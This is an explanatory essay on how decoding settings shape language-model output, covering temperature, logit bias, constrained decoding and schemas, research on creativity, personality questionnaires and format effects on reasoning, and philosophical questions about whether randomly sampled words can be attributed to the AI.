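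A higher temperature brings up rare options sooner. Suppose the first word of a story determines its plot, and at T = 1 a common plot has a probability of 99% and an unusual one has 1%. At T = 2, the unusual plot rises to 9%, so an operator would wait about 11 replies for it on average instead of 100.

The formula uses only the logits, so temperature affects good and bad words alike. If a fresh metaphor and a grammatical slip have the same low logit, raising the temperature makes both more common by the same amount. Lowering the temperature makes a model more accurate only when its most probable answer is right, and otherwise makes it repeat its mistake more reliably.

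### The story experiment of 2024

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the popular claim that temperature controls creativity, using Llama 2-Chat 70B, now a very old model. They gave it the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, keeping only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. They compared every story with the one greedy decoding produced.

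Peeperkorn and colleagues used a computer to compare the meanings of 100 stories per temperature and found that they overlapped heavily. Stories written at high temperatures were seldom much further from the greedy story than those written at lower ones. The researchers concluded that a higher temperature helps to find variety sooner in a small sample, but doesn't open up a new range of stories.

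They then asked 36 people to rate five stories each, from a set of 31, on four five-point scales:

- novelty, or how much the story differed from the greedy one;
- typicality, or how far it had the same form as the greedy one;
- cohesion, or how well its sentences and events fitted together;
- coherence, or how easy it was to follow.

Novelty rose by about 0.3 points for each unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points from 0 to 2. Over the same range, the stories became about half a point harder to follow. Temperature had no significant link with typicality or cohesion.

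The novelty effect is small and uncertain. Its margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly double the estimate, and the raters agreed less about novelty than about anything else. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the cut-off at 50 tokens excluded some of the less likely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise have allowed.

### Later tests

Later studies mostly found small effects too. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on four measures of divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. The only significant difference was slightly lower originality at 0.5 than at 1.5. The study made ten such comparisons, counting those for the overall score, so one result of that strength could easily be chance. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible relationship between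 temperature and convergent creativity. (In psychology, convergent thinking means finding an answer that fits a problem.)

*Artificial Phantasia* (2025) tested whether a higher temperature would help Gemini 3 Pro find more imaginative routes to the correct answer in a mental-imagery task. The model's results at 0.1, 0.55 and 1 did not differ significantly.

The guides are right about the direction of some effects. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) distinguishes useful invented content from defective invented content. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 reduced the defective kind from 5.0% to 4.5% in GPT-4o mini, and the useful kind from 13.4% to 12.4% in DeepSeek-V3. The gain in precision and the loss of invention were both small for such a large change in temperature.

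High temperatures change the output substantially, mostly for the worse. At each step, *Before and After Temperature* (2026) takes the model's most plausible tokens, which together hold about 90% of the probability before temperature is applied, and measures their share afterwards. That share was 98.2% at T = 0.8 and 86.8% at T = 1.5. At the higher setting, a 20-token sentence would contain two or three tokens from outside the plausible set, which the study treats as a sign of incoherence. The same kind of measurement could not distinguish T = 0.8 from T = 0.3. An operator may therefore notice little difference within the ordinary range, and raising the temperature far above 1 may make sentences incoherent before it improves the ideas.

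### Getting variety from the prompt

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared temperature with prompting on the same task. They ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o, asked for ten fitness product ideas in each, and gave the same task to 99 people. They sorted every idea by its purpose, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. When combinations are counted, two descriptions of the same kind of product count as one idea.

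They also tried two kinds of instruction. One gave each session a persona, either a well-known fitness entrepreneur or an ordinary character, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The other told the model to write short titles, revise them to be more different, and then expand them into full ideas. The table shows how many combinations each method covered for GPT-4o and a newer model with no temperature setting.

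| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 68 |
| Plain request at T = 1.5 | 97 | No such setting |
| Titles first, then revision | 162 | 144 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision | 264 | 263 |
| 99 people | 208 | 208 |

Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 added 8 combinations, while the ordinary personas added 119. At a temperature of 2, the replies were often too garbled to classify. Two AIs each sorted the ideas into categories, and the plain request came last both times.

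Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to where each session starts. People begin with different experiences, but every new session of a model begins with the same probabilities. A persona changes those probabilities before the first idea, so the retired politician and a software engineer start from different ones. Raising the temperature only flattens the probabilities that all the sessions share.

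Training can narrow these shared probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters still tended to prefer the more typical wording. Suppose that training rewards typical text with weight α and holds the model close to its earlier probabilities with strength β. Among equally good replies, the trained model then follows

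new probability ∝ (earlier probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2. Three equally funny jokes with earlier probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 66%, 24% and 11%. If each joke were a single token, halving the temperature would have the same effect.

An operator could therefore restore the lost variety among the three jokes by doubling the temperature. But this would also weaken whatever the model had learned in training about which jokes are funny, because a higher temperature flattens every preference, good or bad. With jokes of ordinary length, doubling the temperature wouldn't restore the earlier probabilities of whole jokes, because temperature acts on each token separately.

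Zhang, Yu and colleagues change the request instead of the temperature. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. In poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one text at a time. After a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on human preferences, its poems kept 23.8% of the original model's diversity with single requests and 66.8% with verbalized sampling, so much of the variety was evidently still in the weights. The method gave a better balance of diversity and quality at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, so operators who can still set the temperature can use both.

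The stated probabilities may contribute less to diversity than the request for several answers. When people rated the difference between pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling beat the plain list more clearly for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when simply asked for many answers, but 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

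### Personality questionnaires at different temperatures

Researchers also give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality. The best-known questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). The model typically rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

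Temperature can both widen the spread of these answers and shift their average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 2%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 60% for one statement, and 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% for another. The table shows the average answer and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement: average | 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
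| Strong agreement: spread | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Neutral answer: average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Neutral answer: spread | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which on average moves a strong answer towards the middle of the scale, because most of the other options lie in that direction. A personality score can therefore change with temperature even though the model's logits for every statement stay the same.

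In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six small models a 60-statement questionnaire at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion rose (0.50). The other three traits showed no significant trend. The researchers compare this with research that links creativity in people to high extraversion and low neuroticism. A simpler possible explanation is that the scores drifted towards the middle of the scale, if the models started above the midpoint on neuroticism and below it on extraversion. Each model answered each statement only once per temperature, so a change in the average answer is hard to distinguish from a wider spread of answers. The answers were fairly steady up to about T = 0.5 and unstable above it.

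Studies that stay at or below T = 1 tend to find less change. *Beyond BFI* (2025) reports minimal variation for GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B from 0 to 0.99. One of Llama's scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.45 at every temperature from 0 to 0.5. Older models could vary more. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which temperature changed GPT-3's scores on every trait in a six-trait test except honesty-humility.

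In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, with three runs each at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 1 and the default. Scores on the two broad personality tests were very stable, while those for anxiety and depression varied most. Psychologists similarly find that people's symptoms change more than their personalities.

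The comparison has two weaknesses. Fedorinina and colleagues pooled the variation between repeated runs with the variation between temperatures, so their figures don't show how much temperature caused. They also divided the spread by the average score, which makes low scores look unstable. A spread of 1 point is 50% of an average of 2 but less than 2% of an average of 60. Some of the largest values came from symptom scales with very low averages, although Fedorinina and colleagues argue that the variation there is real.

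Political questionnaires usually use similar scales, so the same arithmetic applies. A model that consistently gives strong left-wing or right-wing answers would look more moderate at a high temperature, even though it scores the statements the same way. Measurements of this effect are hard to find, and a study that reports a model's politics at a single temperature can't rule it out.

A persona can target a particular trait, which temperature can't. An operator can ask for an extravert or an introvert, but a higher temperature pushes strong answers of either kind towards the middle. But *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) told models to act high or low on each Big Five trait and found that none did so consistently. A chatbot's apparent personality may also depend on the context of the chat. Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people and the chatbots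 they regularly used to fill in the same questionnaires, and each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88. This could mean that the chatbots had adapted to their users, or only that people and chatbots in general score high on the same scales.

### Trait, mood or noise

In people, a trait is a characteristic that lasts over time, appears in many situations and distinguishes one person from another. A trait that belongs to an AI should at least persist through ordinary changes in temperature, which don't alter the model's weights. The model's score on the trait can change as long as it keeps its place relative to other models, just as a tall child can stay tall for the class while everyone grows.

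Some characteristics pass this test. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) ranked models on two word-association tests at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. The rankings were similar across temperatures, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. In Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's study, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness differed between models and showed no significant trend with temperature, so they are the best candidates for traits. Neuroticism is the weakest candidate because it changed most with temperature and did not differ significantly between models.

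Passing the test isn't enough to establish a personality. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) repeated its tests 100 times per model and found the scores much less stable than people's. A stable score may also reflect a habit of giving acceptable answers. In Fedorinina and colleagues' study, 18 of the 22 models scored high on a scale designed to catch people who present themselves too favourably. Many models' explanations also described their answers as those of a balanced, hypothetical person. This habit could belong to the AI, since it comes from training, but it would be a different trait from the calmness or warmth the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Questionnaire answers may also not match behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested 12 open models at three temperatures and with three prompts, and its subtitle refers to a "dissociation"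 between models' self-reports and their behaviour.

Temperature is a poor candidate for a personality trait because an operator can change it between two requests without changing what the model has learned. It seems more like a mood, which comes and goes and affects almost everything a person does. However, a mood shifts a person's answers in a particular direction, such as making them gloomier on many subjects, whereas a high temperature makes a model's usual tone less consistent, whether that tone is gloomy or cheerful.

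Temperature is closest to a control on the amount of noise. The noise can have predictable effects, such as moving strong answers towards the middle, as careless box-ticking does in a survey of people. In one respect, the operator also sets something like a trait. We call some people steady and others erratic, and a chatbot at T = 1.5 is more erratic than the same chatbot at T = 0.5. Whether the AI itself has become more erratic, or only its replies, depends on whether the decoder is part of the AI.

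## Banning tokens and forcing formats

Temperature applies the same formula to every token, whatever the token means. Other controls let an operator single out particular words or block any output that doesn't fit a required format, so they look much more like the operator deciding what the AI says.

### Logit bias

A logit bias is a number that the operator attaches to a token. The decoder adds it to the token's logit before the softmax:

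p(i) = exp(z(i) + b(i)) / Σ exp(z(j) + b(j))

A bias of 1 multiplies a token's probability relative to any token without a bias by 2.7. The table shows how different biases on "frozen" change the lake example at T = 1.

| Bias on "frozen" | cold | deep | frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| +1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| +3 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| +100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

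A bias of −100 divides the token's odds by about 10 to the power 43, which amounts to a ban. A bias of +100 makes the system write "frozen" at every step until it reaches the maximum length. Unlike temperature, a bias can change the ranking of the tokens, so at +3 even greedy decoding picks "frozen" to describe the lake.

Bans apply to tokens rather than meanings, so if an operator bans "frozen", the model can still write "iced over" or build the word from smaller tokens, such as "fro" and "zen". The ban also blocks "The lake is not frozen", because the decoder removes the token regardless of the rest of the sentence.

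### How constrained decoding works

A logit bias stays the same throughout a reply, while constrained decoding changes which tokens are banned at every step so that the finished reply fits a format. The most common format is JSON, a notation for data that other software can read. The operator writes a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each may take.

Suppose an app for skaters needs one field, "frozen", with the value true or false. Ignoring spaces, the only two legal replies are {"frozen":true} and {"frozen":false}. At each step:

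- the model calculates its logits as usual;
- the software compares the text so far with the schema and finds every token that could continue it towards a legal reply;
- it sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest to add up to 100%;
- the decoder picks a token, and the software updates its record of the text.

Most of this reply has just one possible text, so the model's probabilities matter only when the decoder has to pick true or false.

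Many formats are too complex for a list of fields and need a grammar, which is a set of rules for building legal texts, such as the rules for a programming language. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how software follows a grammar when the model's tokens are shorter than the grammar's words. The software's parser tracks completed words, and its lexer tracks the letters of an unfinished one. In the paper's example, the grammar's operators that begin with "bv" are bvand, bvlshr and bvor. Once the model has written "(bv", the parser has registered only the bracket, but the lexer has narrowed the next word to those three. The next token can start with "a", "l" or "o", so the software masks "x".

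### When "It depends" is not allowed

A user asks whether it is safe to walk on the lake. Assume each possible answer is a single token, and the model gives "It depends" a probability of 90%, "Yes" 6% and "No" 4%. The operator's product accepts only "Yes" or "No", so the mask removes "It depends". "Yes" has 6 of the remaining 10 percentage points, so the system outputs "Yes" 60% of the time.

The mask hasn't changed the ratio of "Yes" to "No". An operator could get the same 60% "Yes" rate without a mask by regenerating the reply until it was "Yes" or "No", which would take ten attempts on average. But a model that gave "It depends" 10%, "Yes" 54% and "No" 36% would produce the same forced answers. Anyone who sees only those answers can't tell whether the model would have said "It depends" 90% of the time or 10%.

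Asking the model to answer yes or no can lead to a different result than using a mask alone. A model that has read this instruction might give "No" a probability of 80%, since that is the cautious answer when no qualification is possible. A mask alone uses the probabilities the model assigned when it could still qualify its answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left masking without a format instruction in the prompt out of its experiments because the resulting text was incoherent.

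### Openings that rarely lead to a legal sentence

With longer replies, masking can also distort the relative probabilities of the legal replies. Suppose a model begins a sentence with X 90% of the time and with Y 10% of the time. Without masking, it finishes the sentence legally 1% of the time after X and 90% of the time after Y.

| Opening | Probability | Legal finish | Legal sentences | Share of legal sentences | Share under masking |
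|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| Y | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% | 10% |

Without masking, Y would make up 91% of the legal sentences the model writes, but masking produces X in 90% of outputs. The mask allows any token that can still lead to a legal sentence, including X. The decoder therefore keeps X at 90%, then removes nearly everything the model was likely to write after it.

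Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, and the success rate fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and whenever it started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000.

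Özgü and colleagues use the same grammar to calculate the distortion for a model in which each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should make up 1 in 17 outputs, but with masking it makes up half.

### Correcting the distortion

The correct probability for each token is proportional to

probability of the token × chance that the model would then finish legally

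In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for X and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for Y, which restores the 9% and 91%. However, the second factor takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses repeated samples to estimate how likely each permitted opening is to lead to a legal finish. It starts by treating every permitted opening as certain to lead to one, as masking does. After each sample, it lowers its estimates to account for the probability the mask removed along the way. If the mask acts immediately after the opening, one sample starting with X lowers the estimate for X from 100% to 1%. The next sample then has an 8% chance of starting with X. Once the method has also sampled Y, that chance reaches the correct 9%.

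Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp learns slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On most problems ASAp moved closer to the model's own distribution over legal texts, but on some it had barely improved by the end. It solved about the same set of problems as ordinary masking. On one programming problem ASAp was correct 1,588 times and masking 12 times, while on another ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times. Matching the model's distribution more closely doesn't help when the model's most probable legal answer is wrong.

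Later methods are faster. *The Parser Already Knows* describes SHIM, a small program that uses 1,000 unconstrained replies to estimate how often the model finishes legally from each point in the grammar. During generation it adds the logarithm of its estimate to each permitted token's logit, so it acts as a logit bias that changes at every step. On average, its full versions came four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They took at most 25% longer than masking, whereas ASAp could take 20 times as long.

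*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a sampling method from the same family as Karan and Du's. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to suit the grammar, which raised scores for greedy decoding under a mask by an average of 9.8 points, so training can provide part of the remedy. The distortion also affects speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a fast method draft tokens for the main model to check. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of these systems still samples from the step-by-step masked distribution.

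*AdapTrack* (2025) goes back and revises earlier tokens when the mask has removed a lot of probability. The claim in its title, that this doesn't distort the model's "output intent", is too strong. In the example with X and Y, the model would write an illegal sentence about 90% of the time without the mask. The corrected method gives the right proportions among the other 10%, but a legal sentence still isn't what the model would usually have written.

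### Do formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% when it answered in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%.

These figures come from tests that requested a format in the prompt, without masking any tokens. Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, an option that guarantees valid JSON. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in this mode put its answer before its reasons in every reply, so the reasons could not inform the answer. Required formats worked better for classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved substantially with JSON mode when it had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, possibly because the format limited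 it to the available options.

Kurt disputed the findings in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained generation. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo found the rebuttal convincing for Llama 3 8B, where poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of an AI to extract the answers explained most of the loss. Castillo's agreement gives that result more weight, since the company had an interest in it, but he still concluded that formats can hurt performance.

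Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They compared the same prompts with and without a mask, using six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Either the request or the mask caused a significant loss in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the loss appeared without the mask. When the model answered freely and then converted its answer in a second step, most of the loss disappeared.

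Masking still sharply lowers accuracy in some cases. GPT-5.4-nano solved 88.9% of the mathematics problems in free text but only 29.5% when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It often wrote in the answer field that it would solve the problem, instead of giving a solution. An older model in the same family solved 86.7% under the same conditions, so the newer model's training probably caused the drop.

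Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. On hard competition problems, asking for detailed JSON made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (89.3% and 88.7%) but reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5. The two results are compatible because Fan used harder problems and a much longer schema, and many of Haiku's replies in that study reached the length limit before they were finished.

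Fan also compared several ways of getting structured replies from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. One was a forced function call, which requires the model to reply by filling in the inputs to a piece of software.

| Method | Correct answers | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
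| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With the forced call, the model filled in the fields without writing any reasoning first. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used it for only 8 of 100 problems and its accuracy returned to 57%. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from the lack of reasoning before the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the model reason freely until it writes a particular trigger, after which the software applies the format.

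Current reasoning models already work in roughly this order, which helps explain why forced formats reduce their accuracy less. Lee and colleagues found that letting a model think first nearly removed the loss on reasoning tasks, but not on writing tasks. Even strong models may lose a little accuracy on hard problems. In Fan's test on AIME, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

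### Whose statement is a forced answer?

A form with tick boxes is the closest everyday comparison. If a form offers only "Yes" and "No", a person who ticks "Yes" has chosen it over "No", but the form's designer ruled out "It depends". Reporting the tick as "she said yes" leaves out that restriction, and we can't tell from the tick whether she would have preferred a qualified answer.

The forced "Yes" about the lake fits this description. The AI's probabilities favoured "Yes" over "No" by 6 to 4, so that preference can be credited to the AI, but the operator is responsible for excluding "It depends". A user who walks onto the ice because "the AI said yes" has unknowingly relied on both the AI's preference and the operator's restriction.

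A person filling out a form can leave a question blank or write "it depends" in the margin, but a masked model can do so only if the schema has a field for comments. The model also may not know the options if the operator leaves them out of the prompt, whereas a survey respondent usually reads them before answering.

Researchers who use models to label texts accept the tick-box description. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, the standards belong to the researcher, and the model is an instrument that applies them, like a trained coder following a codebook. That is sensible for labelling company reports, but it suits the lake example less well because the user wants advice and has never seen the codebook.

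Token bans look more like an editor's cuts. An editor can remove a swear word from an interview without changing the speaker's claims, but other cuts can reverse a claim. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to "not", 8% to "safe" and 2% to "thin" after "The ice is". If an operator has banned "not", the system writes "The ice is safe" 80% of the time. An honest editor could not present that as the speaker's view, even though the remaining words are all the speaker's own.

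A ban also differs from an editor's cut because it acts before the sentence is complete, and the model then continues from whatever the decoder picked. If the ban leads to "The ice is safe", for example, the model may go on to recommend skates. Those later words fit an opening that the model would seldom have produced without the ban, so lifting the ban afterwards wouldn't recover the original reply.

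Operators sometimes write part of the AI's reply themselves, most plainly when they prefill it with an opening such as "Yes, the lake is frozen because". The model continues as if it had written those words itself. It then gives its own reasons for a claim the operator chose, much as a debater argues for an assigned side.

A large positive bias or a schema with only one legal value has the same effect. If the skating app's schema allows only "true" for "frozen", the reply is the operator's statement presented as the model's. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes constrained generation, describes the idea as "let the schema speak first". If the schema allows two values, though, the operator is only asking a question about the lake and limiting the answers.

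Most real uses fall between these extremes, and the probability that the model would have given a permitted answer without the mask helps show where. In the yes-or-no example, it was 10%. If it had been 99.9%, the mask would almost never have changed anything, and the reply would be as much the AI's as any other. This probability should include every answer with a permitted meaning, whatever its wording. A model asked a casual question would almost never write {"frozen":true} without the mask, but if it would have said "Yes, it's frozen", the mask has changed only the format.

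Counting the decoder as part of the speaker doesn't have to make a forced "Yes" the system's own free answer. The software that applies masks can be part of the system, but it is more plausible to treat the schema that determines the mask as something the operator gives the system, like an instruction. Similarly, a lawyer's demand that a witness answer yes or no isn't part of the witness, even though the vocal cords used to answer are.

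### Which controls remain

An operator who runs an open-weight model can use all these controls, and common serving software includes tools for constrained decoding. Hosted models offer fewer controls. Structured outputs (replies that follow an operator's schema) are still widely available, but several developers have withdrawn more direct ways to dictate a reply.

Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google returns an error if a request ends with a partly written reply for the model to continue. Operators often used these partial replies to prevent an introduction or to make the model start writing JSON. Google tells them to use instructions or structured outputs instead.

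With Claude Opus 5.5, operators can no longer require the model to call a tool, such as a weather service, in every reply. Anthropic now tells them to explain in the prompt when a tool applies, and the model decides whether to call it. An optional strict setting makes the tool's inputs fit the schema. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Fan's results suggest one, since a forced call can leave a model no room to reason, but they come from a much older model by another developer.

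Some of OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept logit bias, but GPT-5 can write text under a grammar that the operator supplies. In an example from Microsoft, which offers the model through Azure, the operator also requires GPT-5 to use the tool that applies the grammar. The user asks for the area of a circle, and the grammar requires a line ending in a question mark followed by a line ending in an exclamation mark. GPT-5 works out the area, but the operator's grammar determines how each line is punctuated at the end.

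Operators of these hosted models can therefore still set the output format, even where they can no longer write the first words of the answer. Whether a format with only two allowed answers misrepresents the model depends largely on the operator, who could add "It depends" as a third. In the lake example, the model would choose that answer 90% of the time.

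## Whether randomly chosen words can be attributed to the AI

An operator who bans a word or imposes a format makes a decision that other people can examine, but in ordinary sampling nobody chooses each particular word. If a chatbot has a 9% chance of calling a lake frozen and does so, the developer, operator and user have done the same things as in the other 91% of cases. Only the random numbers were different, so it is unclear whether the word is the AI's own.

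### Where the chance enters

The Gumbel-max method is the way of drawing a token, mentioned earlier, that adds random noise to each logit. It separates the model's contribution from the contribution of chance, since the software picks the token with the highest total:

z(i)/T + g(i)

Here g(i) is the noise for token i. To get it, the software takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(−ln u). About half of the results lie between −0.3 and 1.2.

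Suppose the noise in the lake example is 0.3 for "cold", −0.4 for "deep" and 2.5 for "frozen".

| Token | Noise | Total at T = 0.5 | Total at T = 1 | Total at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| deep | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| frozen | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The chosen word is "frozen" at T = 1 and T = 2, and "cold" at T = 0.5. Any one token has about an 8% chance of getting noise of 2.5 or more.

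Apart from rounding differences, the text is therefore a fixed function of the weights, the prompt, the settings and the noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues use this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) to work out what a model would have generated in other circumstances. Their software saves the state of the random number generator at each step, changes part of the text, and replays the same noise. In their example, the original output gives the model's favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple" and the same noise is replayed, the new output describes purple as the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, the output contains no such comparison and includes thanks to the user for asking. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same technique to student writing, replaying the noise after changing the score requested in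 the prompt.

The answers to such questions depend on the sampling method as well as the model. In the earlier comparison of two temperatures, which used a single random number per word, raising T from 1 to 2 changed the word about a quarter of the time. With Gumbel-max noise, the same rise changes the word only 17% of the time, although both methods give each word the same probability at a given temperature. Chatzi and colleagues note that, in general, different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but differ in what would have happened otherwise. This matters for attribution because people often judge whether a remark was in character by asking whether the speaker would have made it in slightly different circumstances, and for a sampled word the model alone doesn't determine the answer.

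### The luck objection

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about human decisions. Libertarians about free will (a view unrelated to political libertarianism) hold that people have free will and that they could not have it if earlier events settled everything they do. Critics reply with the luck objection. Suppose a witness and a duplicate with the same past, character and reasons both deliberate, and the witness tells the truth while the duplicate lies. Nothing about the witness explains the difference, so it seems to be luck rather than something the witness did.

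Unlike two people, two runs of a language model can have exactly the same past. With the same weights, prompt and settings, one run may produce "cold" and the other "frozen", and saved random numbers would show exactly where they diverged. Anyone who identifies the AI with its weights can say that the AI gave the word its 9% probability and that a random draw then selected it.

Counting the decoder as part of the AI doesn't settle whether randomly chosen words can be attributed to the AI. If a muscle spasm makes someone knock over a glass, it is still an accident, even though the spasm happened inside that person's body.

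The objection is much weaker when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, as in the earlier example of "Paris" at 99.9%. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.1%, its noise has to exceed the noise for "Paris" by more than 6.9 to change the outcome.

### Kane: reasons for either outcome

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, answers the luck objection with cases in which chance could have spoiled an act but didn't. An assassin aims at a prime minister, but undetermined events in his nervous system may make his arm waver. If he hits his target, he is responsible, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do, and he is as guilty with a 50% chance of success as he would be if he were certain to succeed. A miss would be mere chance, since he never wanted to miss.

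Kane's harder case is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and get help and to go on for the sake of her career. Kane imagines two networks of neurons in her brain, one working towards each choice and each creating noise that hinders the other. Whichever she chooses, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses at the time, so Kane concludes that either choice would be her own.

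Kane admits that chance affects which of the businesswoman's efforts succeeds, but denies that this removes her responsibility. The assassin example supports that claim better than the businesswoman example does, because chance can only frustrate the assassin's single aim. In the businesswoman's case, chance helps to select between two aims, which is what the luck objection was about.

In the lake example, "cold" and "deep" could each be a sensible continuation, so either might pass Kane's test if a model can have reasons at all. "Frozen" looks more like the assassin's miss if nothing in the conversation supports it. If the user has mentioned three weeks of hard frost, though, there is some reason to choose the same 9% word. Because Kane's test is about reasons, a rare continuation can pass it while a common one fails.

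A reasoning trace can come closer to the businesswoman's position than a single token can, because the model may write out a case for each answer before choosing one. Either answer would then have reasons behind it. Those reasons must come before the answer, since a model will also produce reasons for an opening that an operator wrote for it.

The source of the noise is still an important difference between the two cases. Kane says that the noise in the businesswoman's case comes from her own will, because each desire interferes with the other. A sampler's noise is equally strong whether or not the model has competing answers. The network controls how much the noise matters, since a small difference in noise can decide between words with close logits but almost never between words whose logits are far apart. The network controls this more directly in experimental systems that set their own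 temperature. But a conflict within the network doesn't produce the noise in either kind of system.

### Dennett: chance before judgement

*On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (Dennett, 1978) starts with cases where chance does no harm. In one example, a device driven by radioactive decay signals whether a person should answer questions with buttons or foot pedals. Anyone can predict that the person will answer yes to "Do fish swim?", even though nobody can predict which limb will move. In another, a shopper wants tomato soup and faces hundreds of identical cans, and chance within the shopper's nervous system determines which can the shopper reaches for.

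A sampler often picks between wordings that make the same claim, such as "The lake is frozen" and "The lake has frozen over". In those cases, the luck objection applies only to the wording.

Dennett then looks for a more important role for chance. In his example, a student named Jones has to choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. Several considerations occur to her, partly by chance, and she picks Swarthmore because of them. After accepting, she thinks of another consideration that would have led her to choose Chicago if it had occurred to her earlier. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences couldn't have predicted her decision, but either decision would have made sense given what she had considered.

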